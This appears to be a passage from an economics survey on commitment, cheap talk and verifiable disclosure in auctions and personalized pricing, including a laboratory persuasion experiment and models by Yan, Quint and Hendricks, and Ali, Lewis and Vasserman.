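Being bound to a known rule can also hurt a bidder. If a seller knows which algorithm chooses his bids, she may be able to manipulate it so that he pays more. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) studies algorithms that avoid this in repeated first-price auctions. An algorithm is strategically robust if a seller who exploits its structure can't earn more from the bidder on average than she would with the best one-time mechanism. For a lone buyer with uniform values, that limit is 1/4 per auction.

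Bidders also respond to doubts about the auctioneer's own commitment. *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* (2023) studies an auctioneer who announces a reserve price but may change it after seeing how an advertiser bids. An advertiser who expects such a change prefers to set a target for its average cost per sale and let the platform's software bid on its behalf. If the auctioneer knows that the advertiser doubts her, her best choice is to announce a reserve of zero.

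### A laboratory test

People who can commit to a scheme may still not know how to use that ability. Lizzeri and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2022, with a game much like the one between the prosecutor and the judge. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red and two blue balls. A receiver won $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and a sender won $2 whenever the receiver guessed red.

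The sender first chose a signaling scheme, which the receiver saw. The sender then learned the colour and could secretly revise the scheme. The message came from the original scheme with a fixed probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent, and otherwise from the revised one. In half the sessions senders could send any message, and in the other half they could only name the true colour or send a neutral message.

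The working-paper version reports 384 student subjects in 24 sessions. Each pair played one round together before the computer matched them with new partners, for 25 paid rounds in all, and the analysis uses the last ten. Lizzeri and colleagues measure how much a sender reveals by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a receiver using Bayes' rule would make. It is 0 if the messages don't help the receiver and 1 if they always reveal the colour. Their predictions were:

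| Chance that the original scheme decides the message | Any message allowed | No false messages allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At 20 percent commitment, the receiver ignores a sender who can lie, but if the sender can't lie, the receiver infers blue from a neutral message. With full commitment, both kinds of sender should reveal the same amount.

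The subjects moved in the predicted directions. When the original scheme had an 80 percent chance of deciding the message and any message was allowed, original schemes scored 0.43 on average and revisions 0.02, so senders promised to be informative and then tried to lie. When false messages were not allowed, original schemes averaged 0.83 and revisions 0.99, so senders revealed more after they learned the colour. Across treatments, more commitment led to more information when lying was possible and less when it wasn't.

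However, the amount of information senders revealed did not match the predictions. Under full commitment, senders who couldn't lie revealed more than senders who could. Lizzeri and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment-blind" senders, who act as if they had no commitment. These senders prove red whenever they can, or lie whenever they can, even though the receiver sees their rule and responds to it.

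The experiment tests whether people use commitment well once they have it. The computer enforced the schemes, so the experiment doesn't show how a bidder could commit to one. The game also differed from an auction. The sender wanted a guess of red whatever the ball's colour, while a buyer wants a low price only if he will buy at it, and the receiver made a simple guess instead of designing an auction.

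The same model does show how much credibility a bidder needs. Suppose the scheme binds the buyer in the running example with probability ρ, and he sends "pooled" whenever it does not. Even if the scheme always reveals a value of 4, a seller who receives "pooled" believes the buyer's value is 1 with probability only 1/(2 − ρ), which reaches 3/4 when ρ is 2/3. If ρ is higher, the buyer can offset his expected cheating by committing to reveal more and still earn 1/2, but if ρ is lower, he earns nothing. Lizzeri and colleagues cite more general studies of partial commitment by Lipnowski and co-authors and by Min, and warn that with more states or actions, more commitment need not consistently increase or decrease the information revealed.

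### Cheap talk before an auction

Cheap talk from a lone buyer achieves nothing, because he always tries to look weak. In Yan's model, bidders also have a reason to look strong, because the seller must give up her outside option to hold an auction and won't do so if they all seem weak.

The seller can bind herself to the auction's rules once she announces them, but she can't promise beforehand how she will react to the messages. In Yan's example, two bidders have values uniform between 1/2 and 2, and the seller's outside option is worth 1. If she could commit to everything in advance, she would set a reserve of 3/2 and hold an auction only if some bidder's value was at least that high, because a bidder's virtual value, 2v − 2, equals the outside option at 3/2.

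Suppose the bidders tell the seller whether their values are above 3/2. If one reports "high" and the other "low", she will want an auction, and the best one for her favours the bidder who reported "low". His virtual value is now 2v − 3/2, while his rival's is still 2v − 2. A bidder whose value is exactly 3/2 can't profit from reporting "high", because he would never pay less than 3/2. If he reports "low", he has a virtual value of 3/2 and beats a "high" rival whose value is below 7/4, at a price that is sometimes below 3/2. He therefore reports "low", and so do bidders with values slightly above his, so the reports no longer separate values above 3/2 from those below.

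The same problem arises at any threshold if the seller holds an auction after mixed reports. So such an auction must be worth no more to her than her outside option. In the example, this requires a threshold of at most about 0.854. The seller then holds an auction only if both bidders report "high", and her best reserve is 1.

More detailed messages wouldn't help. Yan's proof compares two messages that both sometimes lead to a profit. Each has a cutoff, the lowest value at which a bidder who sends it can win. If the cutoffs differed, bidders with values just above the higher one would all send the message with the lower cutoff. The seller would then know that nobody sending the other message has such a value, and she would raise the price for those who send it. So the cutoffs must be equal. Because bidders with higher values never send lower messages, the lower message can then come only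 from bidders at or below the common cutoff, who make no profit. Only one message can therefore lead to a profit, and all the others amount to "low".

The general proof that everyone must report "high" starts from the fact that a bidder who reports "low" makes no profit in equilibrium. If the seller held an auction anyway, she would have to shut him out, since any chance of winning would give some of the bidders who report "low" a profit. But shutting him out would be against her own interest. If his value is near the highest she thinks possible for him, his virtual value is nearly as high as his value, so a revenue-maximizing auction would sometimes let him beat the bidders who reported "high".

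The seller does much better if she can promise beforehand to hold only second-price auctions with the same reserve for everyone. With that promise, the threshold of 3/2 works in the example. In any auction, a bidder with value 1.6 faces a reserve of 3/2 whatever he reports, and reporting "high" guarantees an auction. If both bidders report "low", the best auction earns the seller 27/32, so she prefers the outside option.

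| Seller's position in the example | Auction held if | Reserve | Seller expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | Always | 1 | 1.037 |
| Cheap talk, free to choose any auction | Both values are above 0.854 | 1 | 1.139 |
| Cheap talk, bound to a common reserve | Either value is above 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.296 |
| Full commitment | Either value is above 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.296 |

With two bidders, the promise always lets the seller sustain higher thresholds than she could without it. She gets the full-commitment payoff if the outside option is good enough that she won't hold an auction after two "low" reports. Otherwise she must use a lower threshold, at which she no longer wants to hold an auction after two "low" reports. Messages help her most when, without them, she would be indifferent between an auction and the outside option.

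A government seller may already be under such an obligation. Article 18(1) of the EU's procurement directive requires authorities to treat bidders equally and without discrimination. A seller who holds repeated auctions might also keep the promise for fear of how bidders would respond in later ones. By contrast, a common reserve would remove the reason for the committed bidders in Terstiege and Wasser's model to compete in disclosure.

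Yan's equilibria are fragile because a bidder below the threshold loses nothing by reporting "high", since he then faces a reserve above his value and never wins. Yan therefore adds a tiny cost of lying. Bidders with low values then report them exactly, which tempts the seller to hold auctions she would have avoided. In the example, no threshold survives if she is free to choose any auction. With a common reserve, only a threshold of 1 survives, and she expects about 1.148, not much more than the 1.139 from cheap talk without the promise.

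Cheap talk can also be informative because bidding is expensive. In Quint and Hendricks's model of takeovers, buyers have only a rough idea of their values until they pay for due diligence. The seller commits to admit a fixed number of buyers with the highest indicative bids. A buyer who is unlikely to win would rather not pay, so he has a reason to submit a low indicative bid. Quint and Hendricks assume that due diligence costs enough that a buyer would pay to compete against a single rival only if his own early estimate was higher than the rival's.

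In equilibrium, buyers sort themselves into a limited number of grades, and everyone in a grade sends the same indicative bid. The seller breaks ties within a grade at random, so she may miss the buyer with the highest value. But when there are many potential buyers, both her revenue and the total surplus are higher than if anyone could enter. The indicative bids affect who gets to bid but not the reserve, which is the same for everyone, so a buyer who signals a high value doesn't face a higher reserve.

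### Proof without commitment

A buyer who can prove facts about his value does better than one who can only talk, even if he chooses what to prove after he learns his value. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2023) study such a buyer in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, where he faces one seller and his value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

Suppose first that the buyer must either prove his exact value or stay silent, like a web user who can only accept or refuse tracking. He can't gain from this choice. If silent buyers pay a price p, every buyer with a value above p stays silent, because a buyer who proves his value pays all of it. The seller therefore knows that the silent group includes everyone above p, and her best price for such a group is at least 1/2, the price without any disclosure. The buyer may even lose, because in one equilibrium the seller takes silence as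 a sign of the highest value, so every buyer proves his value and pays all of it.

The buyer can gain if he can prove that his value lies in a range. A student card, for example, could prove that his value is below 1/2, which would serve the same purpose as the high/low test. Ali and colleagues extend this to an equilibrium with cuts at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which give the ranges that Glode and colleagues found best among interval schemes. If the buyer proves one of these ranges, the seller charges the lowest value in it. If he proves any other range, she charges the highest value in it, so he gains nothing by doing so.

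The buyer's expected surplus is 1/6, the same as if he committed to these ranges in advance, so commitment adds nothing when signals are limited to these ranges. A buyer at the bottom of a range gains nothing by proving his exact value to separate himself from buyers with higher values, because the seller would charge him the same price.

Ali and colleagues also show that no equilibrium gives the buyer more than 1/6 on average. It is enough to consider equilibria that divide the values into ranges and in which he always buys, so he gains by lowering the average price. If the top range starts at λ, the seller will charge λ only if λ is at least 1/2. The values below λ pose the same problem on a smaller scale. If P is the lowest possible average price, then

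$$P=\min_{\lambda\ge 1/2}\big[(1-\lambda)\lambda+\lambda^2P\big],$$

which gives P = 1/3 at λ = 1/2. The buyer's average value is 1/2, so he keeps at most 1/6. The fully revealing equilibrium survives too, however, so he may still end up with nothing.

When sellers compete, the all-or-nothing choice is enough for a buyer to gain. Ali and colleagues place two firms at opposite ends of a line from −1 to 1, with a buyer somewhere between them who must buy from one firm and pays a cost equal to his distance from it. Without disclosure, both firms charge 2. A buyer at 0.8 can reveal his location to the distant firm, which then cuts its price to zero, and conceal it from the near one. The near firm infers that he is close and charges 1, so his total cost, including distance, falls from 2.2 to 1.2. This result depends on sellers competing for one buyer, so it doesn't carry over to bidders competing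 for one item.

With a single seller, a buyer who cannot commit loses most in the running example, where his value is 1 or 4. If he can prove his value but decides whether to do so only after learning it, he never proves a value of 4. When he stays silent, the seller is therefore at most 50 percent sure that his value is 1, and she asks for 4. When he proves a value of 1, she asks for 1. Either way he earns nothing. The committed scheme earns him 1/2 because it sometimes makes him reveal a 4. With uniform values the gap is smaller, because he earns 1/6 without commitment and 1/4 from the best random signals.
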